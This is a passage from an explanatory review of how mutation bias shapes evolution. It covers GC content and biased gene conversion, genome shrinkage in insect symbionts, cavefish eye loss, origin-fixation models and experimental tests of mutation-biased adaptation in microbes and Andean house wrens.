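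That alone does not rule out selection, because recombination also helps selection act on each site separately, which might improve a gene's codons. If so, recombining genes should contain more of the codons that suit the cell best, whichever letter they end in. In all 11 groups they instead had more of the less suitable codons ending in G or C, fewer of the best codons ending in A or T, or both. This is good evidence that biased gene conversion occurs in bacteria, but weaker evidence that it accounts for the whole gap. At least one animal, a water flea, seems to need a different explanation. *The mutation landscape of Daphnia obtusa reveals evolutionary forces shaping genome stability* reports that its gene conversion has no significant bias, yet its GC content is 40.9%, where mutation alone predicts 32%.

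Both explanations must also account for the narrow range of S. Effective population sizes differ between species by several orders of magnitude, so the advantage of G and C must be smaller in larger populations. Long and colleagues point out that selection would behave this way if each further increase in GC brought less benefit. Biased gene conversion would do so only if the copying asymmetry were much stronger in small populations, and they see no obvious reason why it should be.

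### Bacteria that live inside insects

If a weak force holds GC content up, weakening it further should let the genome shift towards the composition that mutation favours. Aphids, cicadas and other sap-sucking insects carry bacteria inside their cells that make nutrients missing from sap, and mothers pass these bacteria on in their eggs. *Surfing the vegetal pole in a small population* cites an estimate that an aphid egg receives roughly 1,800 cells of its bacterium, *Buchnera*. Each transfer is a bottleneck that makes the effective population much smaller. The host also supplies much of what a free-living bacterium must make for itself, so many genes matter less than they once did. The bottlenecks and the host's supplies both lower S.

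Hershberg and Petrov used their pathogens to predict the GC content that mutation alone would produce, then compared the predictions with the GC content of bacteria of this kind. In the order that includes *E. coli*, the prediction was about 22% to 25%. Members that can live only inside host cells had 23% to 30%, and the others had 43% to 57%. In the group that includes the tuberculosis bacterium, the prediction was about 42%. The one sequenced species confined to host cells had 46%, and all the others had more than 50%.

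The agreement is striking but rests on only two groups. The comparison is also complicated because bacteria confined to host cells have often lost genes for DNA repair, which can change the mutation bias itself. The bias may have grown stronger in some of them. *Highly Reduced Complementary Genomes of Dual Bacterial Symbionts in the Mulberry Psyllid* (Yasuda, Inoue and colleagues, 2024) reports only 14.0% to 17.9% GC in *Carsonella*, which lives in small sap-sucking insects called psyllids. *Hodgkinia*, a bacterium of cicadas, is an exception. It has one of the smallest genomes known, but 58.4% of it is GC. Either its mutations are biased towards G and C, or some force still favours those bases. Nobody had measured its mutations when Hershberg and Petrov wrote.

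### Genomes that shrink

*Carsonella*'s genome is also tiny, at 158,000 to 174,000 letters, compared with several million for *E. coli*. Mira, Ochman and Moran argued in *Deletional bias and the evolution of bacterial genomes* that bacterial genomes can shrink even if having less DNA to copy brings no benefit. Once selection is too weak to keep a gene working, mutation breaks it, and because deletions remove more DNA than insertions add, the remains gradually disappear.

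To measure that bias, Kuo and Ochman (2009), in *Deletional Bias across the Three Domains of Life*, compared three related genomes in each of 17 groups of organisms. In bacteria and archaea, which are both single-celled, they looked for genes that were broken in one genome but intact in the other two. The intact copies showed the original sequence. Because the first insertion or deletion in a working gene might have mattered to the organism, they used only broken genes with at least three such changes. In animals and yeast, they used long stretches of DNA that do not code for protein.

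Deletions outnumbered insertions in all 17 groups. In most of the bacteria and archaea, deletions also removed at least ten times as many letters as insertions added. The broken genes of *E. coli* had gained 9 letters and lost 8,223. But in primates, the stretches had gained about two letters for each one lost, because a few long insertions outweighed many small deletions. Some of those insertions came from pieces of DNA that copy themselves around the genome.

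Greater drift goes with smaller genomes in bacteria and larger ones in animals and plants. Bobay and Ochman (2017), in *The Evolution of Bacterial Genome Architecture*, attribute this to opposite mutation biases, toward deletion in bacteria and toward insertion in animals and plants. Drift has no direction of its own, so when selection weakens, each genome shrinks or grows according to its mutation bias. If selection for compactness kept bacterial genomes small, weaker selection should let them grow. These opposite trends are some of the best evidence that mutation sets a direction, though the strength of the bias varies a good deal. *Wolbachia*, which also lives inside insect cells, had lost only slightly more DNA than it had gained in the ten regions that Kuo and Ochman examined.

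The genome also stops shrinking after the early losses, because the remaining genes are indispensable and selection on each of them is strong. Mutation therefore removed little beyond what selection had stopped protecting. Related strains of *Buchnera* have kept much the same genes in the same order for more than 200 million years, according to *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*.

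Genomes have also shrunk in some marine bacteria, much as they have in insect bacteria, but drift is unlikely to be the cause. *Random Genetic Drift and Selective Pressures Shaping the Blattabacterium Genome* points out that *Prochlorococcus*, a photosynthetic bacterium of the open ocean, has also lost DNA, GC content and repair genes. It lives in enormous populations, where drift is weak. *The heterogeneous selection landscape of genome evolution in prokaryotes* describes SAR11, another abundant group of marine bacteria, as having some of the smallest genomes of any free-living organism and evolving under strong selection. In nutrient-poor water, a smaller cell with less DNA may well reproduce better.

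### The eyes of cavefish

Fisher allowed that mutation could shrink a useless organ, but doubted that anyone could show an organ to be useless. An eye in a lightless cave is close to a clear example. The Mexican tetra, a small fish, has eyes in rivers but has largely lost them in about thirty caves. The two forms can interbreed, so geneticists can identify the stretches of DNA responsible for the difference. Darwin could not see how eyes might harm an animal in the dark, so he wrote in 1859, "I attribute their loss wholly to disuse". The modern version of his view is that mutations damaging the eye accumulated because selection no longer removed them.

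Crosses between fish from different caves fit this account but don't rule out selection. In 2008 Richard Borowsky mated blind fish from different caves and found that some of their offspring could see. The parents had defects in different genes, and these offspring had inherited a working copy of each gene from one parent or the other. The populations had therefore lost their sight through different mutations, as haphazard damage would predict. But many different mutations can blind a fish, so selection for blindness could also have spread a different one in each cave.

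Three lines of evidence favour selection. The first is that eyes use a lot of energy. Damian Moran and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the eyes and the parts of the brain that serve them use about 15% of a one-gram fish's resting energy, and about 5% of an 8.5-gram fish's. Food is scarce in most caves, so this energy use is probably a serious disadvantage.

Surface fish also enter the caves and breed there, bringing in working versions of the eye genes. This has the same effect as a high rate of mutation back to sight, and mutations that disable the genes are far too rare to outweigh it. Reed Cartwright and colleagues calculated in 2017 that blindness would need a selective advantage of at least 0.005 to evolve despite this immigration. The estimate depends on how many surface fish enter and breed, but the argument is hard to reject for any cave they can reach.

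Meredith Protas and colleagues provided the third line of evidence in 2007 by crossing cave and surface fish and mapping the DNA regions that affect eye size. At every region they found, the cave version made the eye smaller. Some cave versions lowered the number of pigment cells and others raised it. They took the uniform result as a sign of selection and the mixed one as a sign of drift. The inference about pigment is reasonable, but the one about eyes assumes that mutation supplies both increases and decreases in eye size. If nearly all mutations that affect an eye make it smaller, drift will also produce a uniform result.

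Selection may also have removed the eyes indirectly. In cavefish embryos, a gene called *sonic hedgehog* is active over a wider area than in surface fish. When William Jeffery's group increased its activity in surface fish embryos, the eyes degenerated and the fish developed larger jaws and more taste buds. If those changes to the mouth help fish feed in the dark, selection for them could drive the loss of eyes without any mutation bias, even if blindness itself had no benefit.

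The evidence makes it unlikely that mutation and drift alone blinded the Mexican tetra, though they may have contributed more to blindness in caves that surface fish cannot reach.

### A broken gene for vitamin C

A single broken gene avoids most of these difficulties. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, using an enzyme called GULO for the last step. Humans, apes and monkeys have only the remains of the gene for it, with several parts missing. Guinea pigs lost the gene separately, as did many bats. An animal that eats plenty of vitamin C loses little or nothing when the gene breaks. Guy Drouin and colleagues noted in 2011 that the earlier enzymes in the pathway also have other uses, which explains why only this gene was lost repeatedly.

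Even here, selection might have favoured the first mutation that broke the gene, because the enzyme produces hydrogen peroxide, which can damage cells. But once the gene makes no working enzyme, further damage to it has practically no effect on the animal, so the later decay needs no selection. After several deletions, no single mutation can restore the gene. The rate of return in the formula for the balance between two mutation rates is then practically zero, and the broken version ends up in the whole population.

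### Telling decay from selected loss

A trait can therefore decay even when selection does not favour its loss. But *Prochlorococcus* and the cavefish show that selection can produce the same trend, so researchers have to establish the cause separately in each case.

The most informative test is to count mutations before selection acts, predict what they would produce without selection, and compare the prediction with the actual organism. Biologists used this test to discover that mutation alone does not set GC content. The test is much harder for a visible organ, because it requires knowing how a large sample of new mutations affects the organ. That knowledge would also fix the test based on the cavefish crosses, because researchers could check whether the share of eye-reducing changes is higher in the crosses than among new mutations.

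The ratio of protein-altering to silent changes in a gene approaches 1 once selection has stopped maintaining the gene, and a value well below 1 means that selection still removes harmful changes. The ratio can mislead where the mutation rate varies within a gene, a problem that *Bacterial gene 5′ ends have unusual mutation rates* documents. If selection favoured the loss of a gene, the variant responsible would have spread quickly and carried the neighbouring DNA with it, leaving unusually little variation around the gene. New mutations eventually erase that trace, so its absence is only weak evidence that selection did not favour an ancient loss.

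Comparing populations of different sizes is another way to test whether drift or selection caused a loss. Harmful or useless changes that spread by drift should accumulate most in small populations, such as those of bacteria that live in insects, while a loss that selection favours should happen at least as readily in large populations.

Researchers can also measure directly whether losing the trait helps. A large benefit, such as the energy a cavefish saves, is strong evidence for selection. Finding no benefit is much weaker evidence against selection, because in a large population an advantage too small for most experiments to detect can still outweigh an ordinary mutation bias.

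## Introduction bias: the likelier variant arrives first

Fisher and Haldane asked how far repeated mutation can raise the share of a variant that selection opposes. But selection cannot act on a variant until mutation has produced it. Yampolsky and Stoltzfus (2001), in *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution*, argued that this gives mutation a second way to steer evolution. If two improvements are possible and a population has neither, the one that arises more often will tend to appear first and may take over before the other appears. This introduction bias can decide the outcome even when selection is far stronger than the mutation rate, the condition under which mutation pressure fails.

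### Two improvements that a population lacks

The model starts with a haploid population of identical members. Two mutations would each improve on the starting type. The fitter variant raises reproductive success by 2%. The likelier variant raises it by only 1% but arises more often. *Climbing Mount Probable* (Stoltzfus and Yampolsky, 2009) describes a version in which the likelier variant arises at a rate of one in 100,000 per generation. The fitter variant's rate varies between experiments, from the same value down to a thousandth of it or less.

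In each simulated generation, a few individuals may mutate, and carriers of either variant then leave slightly more offspring on average. Most new copies still die out by chance, so several usually arise before one spreads. The run ends when one variant has taken over. Hundreds of runs with the same settings show how often each variant takes over.

In a population of 1,000, the odds in favour of the likelier variant were close to the mutation bias divided by the ratio of the variants' advantages, which was two. The table gives this rule's predictions.

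| Mutation bias | Odds that the likelier variant wins | Share of runs it wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 16 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 64 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

In a population of ten, drift is so strong that advantages of 1% and 2% make almost no difference, and the odds equalled the mutation bias. In much larger populations, up to a million, the odds fell below the values in the table. They still rose with the mutation bias, and the likelier variant usually won if the bias was strong enough.

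Stoltzfus then tested whether stronger selection would overcome the bias. He kept the population at 1,000 and raised both variants' advantages together over a 200-fold range, up to 20% for the fitter variant, but the odds hardly changed. When he lowered both mutation rates together, the odds came closer to the rule, even though mutation pressure would have been weaker. He concludes that mutation and selection do not act as opposing forces here, since a stronger force should have a larger effect.

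The conclusion is right about the overall strength of selection, but the experiment always kept the fitter variant's advantage at twice its rival's. Raising only the fitter variant's advantage would have made it win more often. An advantage twenty times its rival's would outweigh even a tenfold mutation bias.

### Rate of origin times chance of fixation

The rule in the table follows from two quantities that have already appeared. New copies of a variant arise Nu times per generation, and if the variant's advantage s is small, but large compared with drift, Kimura's formula gives each copy a chance of about 2s of reaching fixation. Copies that will eventually take over therefore arise at a rate of

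Nu × 2s

per generation. Let u₁ and s₁ be the mutation rate and advantage of the likelier variant, and u₂ and s₂ those of the fitter one. The odds that the likelier variant wins are the ratio of the two rates:

(N·u₁·2s₁) / (N·u₂·2s₂) = (u₁·s₁) / (u₂·s₂).

The population size cancels out. Doubling a variant's mutation rate improves its odds exactly as much as doubling its advantage does.

Suppose one variant arises ten times as often as another but brings half the benefit. Its odds of winning are 10 × ½, or 5 to 1. For example, in a population of 1,000, a variant with a mutation rate of one in 100,000 and an advantage of 1% arises about once every 100 generations. Each copy has a 2% chance of success, so a successful one arises about every 5,000 generations. The fitter variant, with a rate of one in a million and an advantage of 2%, arises about once every 1,000 generations. Each of its copies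 has a 4% chance of success, so a successful one takes about 25,000 generations to arise, and by then the likelier variant has usually taken over.

Stoltzfus and Yampolsky call this "first come, first served". Losing the first mutant by chance doesn't change the odds, because the next one is also ten times as likely to be the more common kind. Selection affects the result only through each copy's chance of surviving while it is rare, and both variants are seldom present at the same time.

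For neutral or harmful variants, the exact chance of fixation has to replace 2s. Every neutral copy has the same chance, 1/N, so the odds reduce to u₁/u₂. The switching model used earlier for codons uses the same kind of calculation for one change that selection favours and its reverse.

Population geneticists call these origin-fixation models. McCandlish and Stoltzfus (2014), in *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation*, found none before 1969, although Haldane had published the 2s approximation in 1927. Wright derived an equivalent formula by a different route in 1938, but McCandlish and Stoltzfus found no one who cited him for it in the following decades. The missing step was only a multiplication, but Fisher, Haldane and Wright had little reason to take it because they thought adaptation mostly draws on variants already present in the population.

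### Why the older objection does not apply

In Fisher and Haldane's calculation, mutation works against selection. Here selection favours both variants, so mutation only has to supply one copy that survives its early generations, and selection then makes that variant common.

In the example, the likelier variant's advantage of 0.01 is a thousand times its mutation rate. If selection had opposed the variant just as strongly, the variant would have had practically no chance of spreading. Mutation alone would take about 69,000 generations to bring it to half the population, while selection takes several hundred once a successful copy exists.

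The mutation bias therefore works without high mutation rates or neutrality. *Constructive neutral evolution* goes further and attributes the effect to the rarity of new variants. When variants arise rarely, each usually competes only with the old type and spreads or dies out before a better rival appears.

Many biologists of the mid-twentieth century would have rejected the starting point of this argument. The botanist G. Ledyard Stebbins wrote in 1966 that selection directs evolution by sorting combinations from a store of variation that populations have built up over many generations, not by accepting or rejecting mutations as they occur. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* describes the consequence for forecasting, which is that selection alone determines where a population goes if the store already contains everything it needs. Which picture is right depends on how often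 real populations have to wait for the mutations they use, and the mathematics does not settle that.

### From one step to a trend

A bias in each step can change where a population ends up after many steps. Stoltzfus and Yampolsky picture a blind robot that climbs a mountain by reaching for handholds and moves only when it finds a higher one. If it reaches to the left more often than to the right, it climbs up and to the left. On a smooth hill with one summit, the robot takes a roundabout route but still reaches the top. On a jagged mountain, it gets stuck on a peak to the left of where it began.

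By this reasoning, mutation bias changes the final result only where a population has several possible end points. In the two-variant model, each variant is a separate end point. If a population can usefully combine two improvements, the likelier one tends to spread first, but the fitter one can follow. The bias may then affect only the order of the changes.

In 2006 Stoltzfus tested for a longer trend by simulating the evolution of proteins. A change to one part of a protein could alter the effect of changes elsewhere, which created many separate peaks. Each protein started as a random sequence and typically reached a peak after about a hundred steps, each of which improved it. A mutation bias between the letter pairs G–C and A–T, no stronger than those inferred for real species, substantially changed the finished proteins. When the bias favoured G and C, they contained more of the building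 blocks whose codons are rich in those letters. Because the peaks were artificial, the simulation shows that a sustained trend is possible but doesn't show that such trends are common.

### When the improvements compete

The effect almost disappears if both variants are present from the start. When Stoltzfus and Yampolsky repeated their simulation in a population of 10,000, starting with each variant at 0.5%, or fifty copies, the mutation bias made practically no difference to which variant won, however large the bias was.

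If the fitter variant starts with fifty copies, it has about an 86% chance of escaping accidental loss. The two variants then grow side by side, and the fitter one gains on the other by about 1% per generation, which would compound to about 19,000-fold over a thousand generations. When the variants arrive one at a time, the same difference between a 1% and a 2% advantage only doubles the chance of escaping loss.

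Stoltzfus compares the two situations to a buffet and a sushi bar. At a buffet with five apple pies and one cherry pie, a customer who prefers cherry takes cherry. At a sushi bar where a conveyor belt carries five salmon dishes for every tuna dish, a customer who slightly prefers tuna may still eat mostly salmon, because the two are rarely in reach together.

In a large population, new mutations can also supply both variants at the same time. If the population is asexual, the lineages that carry different improvements then compete, which biologists call clonal interference. In the earlier example, with its tenfold bias but a million individuals instead of a thousand, about ten copies of the likelier variant and one of the fitter variant arise in every generation. The likelier variant is more common at first, but the fitter one grows faster. After roughly 300 generations each makes up about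 2% of the population, and from then on the fitter variant is ahead and nearly always takes over.

A much stronger bias could still prevail in this population. If the likelier variant arose a thousand times as often, a successful copy of the fitter one would appear about once every 2,500 generations. The likelier variant would usually have taken over well before then.

Cano, Rozhoňová and colleagues (2022), in *Mutation bias shapes the spectrum of adaptive substitutions*, simulated this decline in a more realistic setting, a genome of 500 codons in which many different mutations could be helpful or harmful. They summarised the influence of mutation by an exponent, β. If one kind of mutation arises ten times as often as another, it is 10^β times as common among the changes that spread in adaptation. A β of 1 therefore means a tenfold excess, a β of 0.5 about a threefold excess, and a β of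 0 none. When the population produced few mutations per generation, β was about 1. As the population size multiplied by the mutation rate increased, β fell towards 0. (In data from three real microbes, it was close to 1.)

*Mutation bias interacts with composition bias to influence adaptive evolution* similarly reports that when many mutants competed under strong selection, mutation bias had no effect on whether simulated populations reached the highest peak available.

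The importance of this limit depends on how often mutations are rare enough for the simple formula to hold. McCandlish and Stoltzfus expect many species to fall outside this strict condition. Fruit flies have evolved resistance to insecticides through the same single-letter changes independently several times, which suggests that a particular mutation does not take long to arise in their populations. Yeast and *E. coli* have even larger populations. The formula may still be a rough guide well beyond the strict condition.

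### Two traits that adapt together

Cano and colleagues' simulations had a limited set of possible improvements, so a large enough population could produce them all. In 2020, Gomez, Bertram and Masel instead modelled asexual populations that can improve two traits indefinitely. Mutations that improve one trait arise more often but bring a smaller benefit than mutations that improve the other, and many such mutations compete at once.

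The trait that would have adapted faster on its own came to dominate, and the other largely stalled. In an asexual population, a lineage that improves the slower trait is likely to be lost, because lineages improving the faster trait outgrow it.

The result therefore depends on what sets a trait's speed of adaptation, meaning the fitness it adds per generation. When mutations are rare, successful ones arise at a rate of 2NUs, where U is the total rate of improvements to that trait. Each adds s to fitness, so the speed is

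2NUs².

A larger benefit speeds up fitness gain both by making a mutation more likely to spread and by adding more fitness once it has spread. A trait with ten times the mutation rate of another and half the benefit per mutation accumulates changes five times as fast, but adds fitness only two and a half times as fast. For small differences, a 1% larger benefit speeds up fitness gain as much as a 2% higher mutation rate.

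When several improvements compete at once, mutation rate matters much less relative to benefit, and it takes a mutation rate about 10% to 12% higher to offset a 1% larger benefit. A large enough mutation bias can still determine which trait adapts, and Gomez, Bertram and Masel found that some biases documented in real organisms are large enough. They also found that when improvements are so frequent and so small that the mutation rate U exceeds the benefit s, a mutation rate only about 2% higher is again enough to offset a 1% larger benefit, even though competition is intense.

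Clonal interference weakens the effect of mutation bias but doesn't always remove it. It removes the effect most completely when there are few possible improvements and the best of them is already in the population. Even then, the direction of the bias matters. *Mutation-biased adaptation is consequential even in large bacterial populations* describes simulations and experiments with two strains of *E. coli* that have different mutation biases and tend to evolve antibiotic resistance by different genetic routes. The effect of the bias did not always fade in larger populations and sometimes grew. It depended above all on how closely the bias matched what selection favoured. If mutation often produces the best variant, competition among mutants will help that variant.

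### A choice among improvements

Introduction bias affects traits differently from mutation pressure. It influences which of several improvements a population adopts, but it gives harmful changes no appreciable help when selection is strong. In a population of 1,000, a new copy with a 1% advantage is e^20, or nearly 500 million, times as likely to reach fixation as one with a 1% disadvantage. The harmful variant would have to arise that many times as often to have equal odds.

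Through mutation pressure, a mutation bias can shift a trait without any selection and, in small populations, against weak selection. The gradual decay of a useless organ therefore does not require an introduction bias among beneficial changes. Repeated adaptation through a population's most common mutations does not show that selection was weak.

The distinction is less sharp for side effects. Two mutations may be equally beneficial in one respect but differ in their other effects. In the *E. coli* experiments, selection favoured resistance to one antibiotic, and strains with different mutation biases evolved it. Those biases helped determine the strains' sensitivities to several other antibiotics, which differed markedly even in large populations.

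## Evidence that mutation bias shapes adaptation, and the dispute over it

If the more likely of two beneficial mutations tends to spread first, organisms should adapt disproportionately through the kinds of mutation that arise most often, and more so when the bias is stronger. This prediction holds up well in microbes, where biologists have done most of the testing because they can identify the exact DNA letter that changed. How far it holds for animals and plants is much less certain. Biologists also disagree over whether to call mutation bias an independent force in adaptation, though part of that disagreement is about terminology.

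### Changes that evolved more than once

Transitions offer a simple test because they arise unusually often in most species. Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2017), in *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation*, collected published cases in which the same beneficial change to a protein had evolved independently at least twice. They required evidence of a benefit beyond repetition, and for most of the changes from nature this came from experiments, usually ones that engineered the change into the gene.

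Without mutation bias, there should be about half as many transitions as transversions. In laboratory experiments, 63 different changes evolved a total of 389 times. Of these occurrences, 304 were transitions and 85 were transversions, so the ratio of transitions to transversions was about seven times what it should be without bias.

In nature, 55 different changes had evolved a total of 231 times. Some let insects survive insecticides or eat poisonous plants, and others help birds' blood take up oxygen at high altitude. The total included 132 transitions and 99 transversions, a ratio of 1.33, which is 2.7 times the 0.5 expected without bias. However, HIV adapting to a single drug accounted for 41 of the transitions and only 4 of the transversions. Without HIV the counts are 91 and 95, which is still nearly twice the ratio expected without bias. The margin of error is also wide, and the ratio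 for the full natural data could be anywhere from 0.66 to 2.6. The natural evidence supports the same conclusion as the laboratory evidence but is a good deal weaker.

Some of these changes may not have been beneficial. A useless mutation can spread because it sits in the same genome as a helpful one, which biologists call hitchhiking, and hitchhikers will reflect the mutation bias whether or not adaptation does. Stoltzfus and McCandlish calculated how many changes would have to be wrongly counted as beneficial to produce the excess of transitions. Even if every wrongly counted change were a transition, they would have to make up more than half of the 63 laboratory changes, which is very unlikely. For the natural changes, the figure is about a quarter, which is less far-fetched, although each of those changes has its own evidence of a benefit.

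### Whether selection favours transitions

The excess would also appear if transitions were better mutations than transversions. Transversions might disrupt proteins more, in which case selection would remove them more often. Lyons and Lauring argued in 2017 that this explains the pattern in two RNA viruses. According to *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution*, measurements of many mutations suggest that transversions may be worse among the most harmful changes, but that the two kinds hardly differ among the most beneficial ones. A difference among harmful mutations matters little here because few of them spread. This evidence against Lyons and Lauring's explanation is incomplete because, as Stoltzfus and McCandlish concede, such measurements cannot detect small differences among the rare beneficial mutations.

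Payne and colleagues found a neater test in 2019, using tuberculosis bacteria that had evolved resistance to antibiotics. The protein building block methionine has only one codon, ATG. Changing the G to an A (a transition) or to a T or C (transversions) produces a codon for isoleucine, so all three mutations result in the same protein. In one collection of resistant bacteria, this replacement had happened by transition 88 times and by transversion 49 times. In another, the counts were 96 and 39. These ratios are roughly four times the one-to-two ratio expected without mutation bias. Stoltzfus (2019), in *Reactionary fringe meets mutation-biased adaptation. 1. The empirical case*, points out that selection between proteins cannot explain this excess of transitions. Selection could still distinguish between the codons themselves, but such selection is usually very weak.

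The *E. coli* experiments of Sane and colleagues also count against the idea, because the strains that produced mostly transversions had the largest share of beneficial mutations.

### Measuring the influence of mutation

A bias towards transitions is only one feature of how a species mutates. To measure the influence of all six types of single-letter change at once, Cano and colleagues fitted their exponent β to real data. In their model, the expected number of adaptive changes from a particular codon to a particular protein building block is proportional to

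f × μ^β,

where f is the codon's share of the genome's codons and μ is the rate at which mutation produces the change. As in their simulations, a β of 1 means that the influence of mutation is proportional, and a β of 0 means that it has none.

Cano and colleagues applied the model to three species. The yeast had adapted to conditions such as high salt and scarce glucose, the *E. coli* to temperature stress, and the tuberculosis bacteria to antibiotics in patients. The mutation rates came from separate studies. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers of each kind of change.

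| Species | Adaptive changes | β (95% range) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | 713 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.21) | 0.68 |
| *E. coli* | 602 | 0.98 (0.71 to 1.25) | 0.41 |
| Tuberculosis bacterium | 4,413 | 0.85 (0.31 to 1.37) | 0.16 |

All three ranges include 1 and exclude 0. Cano and colleagues estimate that hitchhikers make up about 24% of the yeast changes and 13% of the *E. coli* changes. The influence of mutation would remain statistically significant unless those shares reached about 65% and 44%.

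β can be near 1 even when mutation rates explain little about which changes evolve. In the tuberculosis bacterium, a correlation of 0.16 means that the model accounts for less than 3% of the variation. Only a few mutations make the bacterium resistant to any given antibiotic, and a single transversion that protects it from the drug isoniazid evolved 445 separate times. A model with only codon frequencies and mutation rates cannot predict that. Which changes are useful depends on selection, and the useful changes that arise more often tend to evolve more often.

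### Fourteen species compared

Species differ in their mutation biases, which allows another test of the claim about selection against transversions. If transversions were worse in every species, transitions would be common among the adaptive changes of all species, but not especially common in those where mutation produces the most transitions.

Gitschlag, Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2025), in *Molecular adaptation reflects taxon-specific mutational biases*, assembled 5,488 adaptive changes from 14 species, including bacteria, yeast, a slime mould and a malaria parasite. Most of the datasets came from laboratory evolution. The mutation rates for 12 of the species came from separate experiments in which mutations accumulated with little selection. The ratio of transitions to transversions among new mutations varied about tenfold between species.

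Species whose mutations included more transitions also adapted more by transitions, with a β of 0.82 (95% range 0.44 to 1.24). At this β, a species with ten times another's ratio of transitions to transversions among new mutations would have about 6.6 times the other's ratio among adaptive changes. Over all six types of single-letter change, β was 0.71 (0.63 to 0.83), so a tenfold difference among new mutations corresponds to about a fivefold difference among adaptive changes.

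Gitschlag and colleagues then gave each type of change its own baseline, to absorb any advantage or disadvantage that type has across all species. β was still 0.71, with a wider range of 0.53 to 0.91. This result is the best answer to the claim about transversions, because the baseline would absorb any general disadvantage they have. Selection could still produce the pattern if the types of change it favored varied between species in the same way as their mutation biases. But where researchers have measured the benefits of particular adaptive mutations, those benefits have not corresponded to the mutation rates.

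Half of the species contributed 37 changes or fewer, so the figures for individual species are rough. The overall result stayed positive no matter which species Gitschlag and colleagues left out, and also when they removed 40% of the changes as possible hitchhikers.

Competition between mutants might explain why β is somewhat below 1. Another possible reason is that a species uses up the beneficial mutations that arise most often, as *E. coli* seems to have done with transitions. Gitschlag and colleagues note that this could in theory even reverse the relationship, because populations would rely on rarer kinds of mutation once the common ones ran out. They found no sign of a reversal in their data, which mostly cover short periods.

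### Moving a mutation hotspot

A more direct test is to change only the mutation bias. Horton and colleagues did this in 2021 with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. They disabled the gene that controls its flagellum, the tail it swims with, and put the bacteria on soft agar, where they would starve unless they could swim to fresh food. Within days the bacteria had evolved to swim again, through mutations that made a gene regulator for nitrogen use take over the lost gene's role.

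According to *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution*, one strain adapted through the same single-letter change in the gene *ntrB* more than 95% of the time, while another adapted through mutations in several genes. The strains' copies of *ntrB* also differed in a few letters that do not affect the protein. Horton and colleagues suspected that these silent letters created a hotspot, a position that mutates unusually often. When they edited the letters to remove the hotspot, the first strain no longer adapted mainly through that change. When they built the hotspot into the other strain, that strain began to adapt mainly through it. The edits did not change the protein, so a difference in selection is an unlikely explanation.

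*Mutational hotspots lead to robust but suboptimal adaptive outcomes in certain environments* (Flanagan, Horton and Taylor, 2023) reports a follow-up experiment on two versions of one strain that differed only in six silent DNA letters. The version with the hotspot swam again after two to six days, nearly always through the same mutation. The version without it took three to nine days on a rich medium and up to 13 days on a poor one, and the mutations that restored swimming depended on the medium. On the rich medium, 20 of the 27 identified mutations were in *glnA*, a gene that bacteria need to take up nitrogen from ammonium. On the poor medium, where ammonium was the only source of nitrogen, 12 of 21 were in *ntrB*.

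The hotspot did not always produce the best mutant. On the poor medium, 13 of 16 mutants that had evolved there without the hotspot swam faster than the usual hotspot mutant, and the fastest of them outcompeted it when the two grew together. The weaker hotspot mutation still spread because it appeared first. When Flanagan and colleagues put non-swimming bacteria with and without the hotspot on the same plate, those with the hotspot swam first on 11 of 12 plates and tied on the other.

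A broken DNA repair gene alters the mutation bias across the whole genome, whereas a hotspot affects a single position. In 2015 Couce and colleagues exposed 192 cultures of *E. coli* to rising doses of the antibiotic cefotaxime. Some cultures had normal repair, and others had a defect that produces either mostly transitions or mostly one type of transversion. The resistant bacteria from each defective strain tended to carry the kind of mutation that strain produced most.

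Sane and colleagues covered a wider range, from 97% transitions to 98% transversions, but they measured the effects of new mutations and did not let the strains adapt. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, take this result as direct support for the idea that a shift in mutation bias "can redirect adaptive evolution". Sane's experiment showed only that such a shift alters the supply of beneficial mutations. The evidence that adaptation follows that supply comes from experiments such as Couce's.

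These manipulations show that mutation bias can change how a population adapts, but the biases were extreme. Some of Sane's strains also mutated about 250 times as fast as normal *E. coli*. The evidence that ordinary biases of a few-fold affect adaptation still comes mainly from the comparisons within and between species.

### Haemoglobin in Andean house wrens

The best-known case in a wild animal is the house wren, a songbird that lives at a wide range of altitudes in the Andes. Galen and colleagues reported in 2015 that the wrens have two versions of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. They differ in one amino acid, valine in the original and isoleucine in the newer version. Engineered haemoglobin with isoleucine held oxygen 34% more strongly, which should help where oxygen is scarce, and the isoleucine version was more common at higher altitudes.

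The mutation responsible is a transition at a CpG site, a place where a C is followed by a G. In birds and mammals these sites mutate unusually often, because cells attach a chemical tag to the C that makes it unstable. Other mutations can also make haemoglobin bind oxygen more tightly, and Galen and colleagues found a rare one in the wrens. They suggested that the isoleucine version became the common one because the mutation for it arises more often.

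Stoltzfus and McCandlish, in *Mutation-biased adaptation in Andean house wrens*, welcome the finding but list several gaps in the evidence. Nobody had measured the mutation rate at this site. Galen and colleagues inferred it from related birds, in which the site had evolved about five times as fast as others. Nor had anyone measured whether wrens with the isoleucine version survive or reproduce better in the mountains. The variant might also have been present before the wrens moved uphill, in which case its mutation rate would matter less.

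A single case cannot show that the mutation rate made the difference, since some adaptive changes will fall on CpG sites by chance. In 2019, Storz and colleagues therefore compared 35 pairs of bird populations from high and low altitudes. They identified ten different haemoglobin changes that probably helped birds adapt to altitude. Six were at CpG sites, where about one would be expected by chance. The sample is small, but the excess is statistically significant and makes the explanation for the wrens more plausible.

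### The conditions that critics set

The main critics are the evolutionary biologists Erik Svensson and David Berger. In *The Role of Mutation Bias in Adaptive Evolution* (2019), they found "little support for mutation bias as an independent force in adaptive evolution". They accepted that it can interact with selection in small populations with little existing variation. In 2022 Svensson wrote that mutation bias is unlikely to matter unless populations are small, selection is weak, mutation rates are high or genes interact in a special way. Cano, Couce and colleagues replied in *Misrepresenting biases in arrival* that none of these conditions is necessary.

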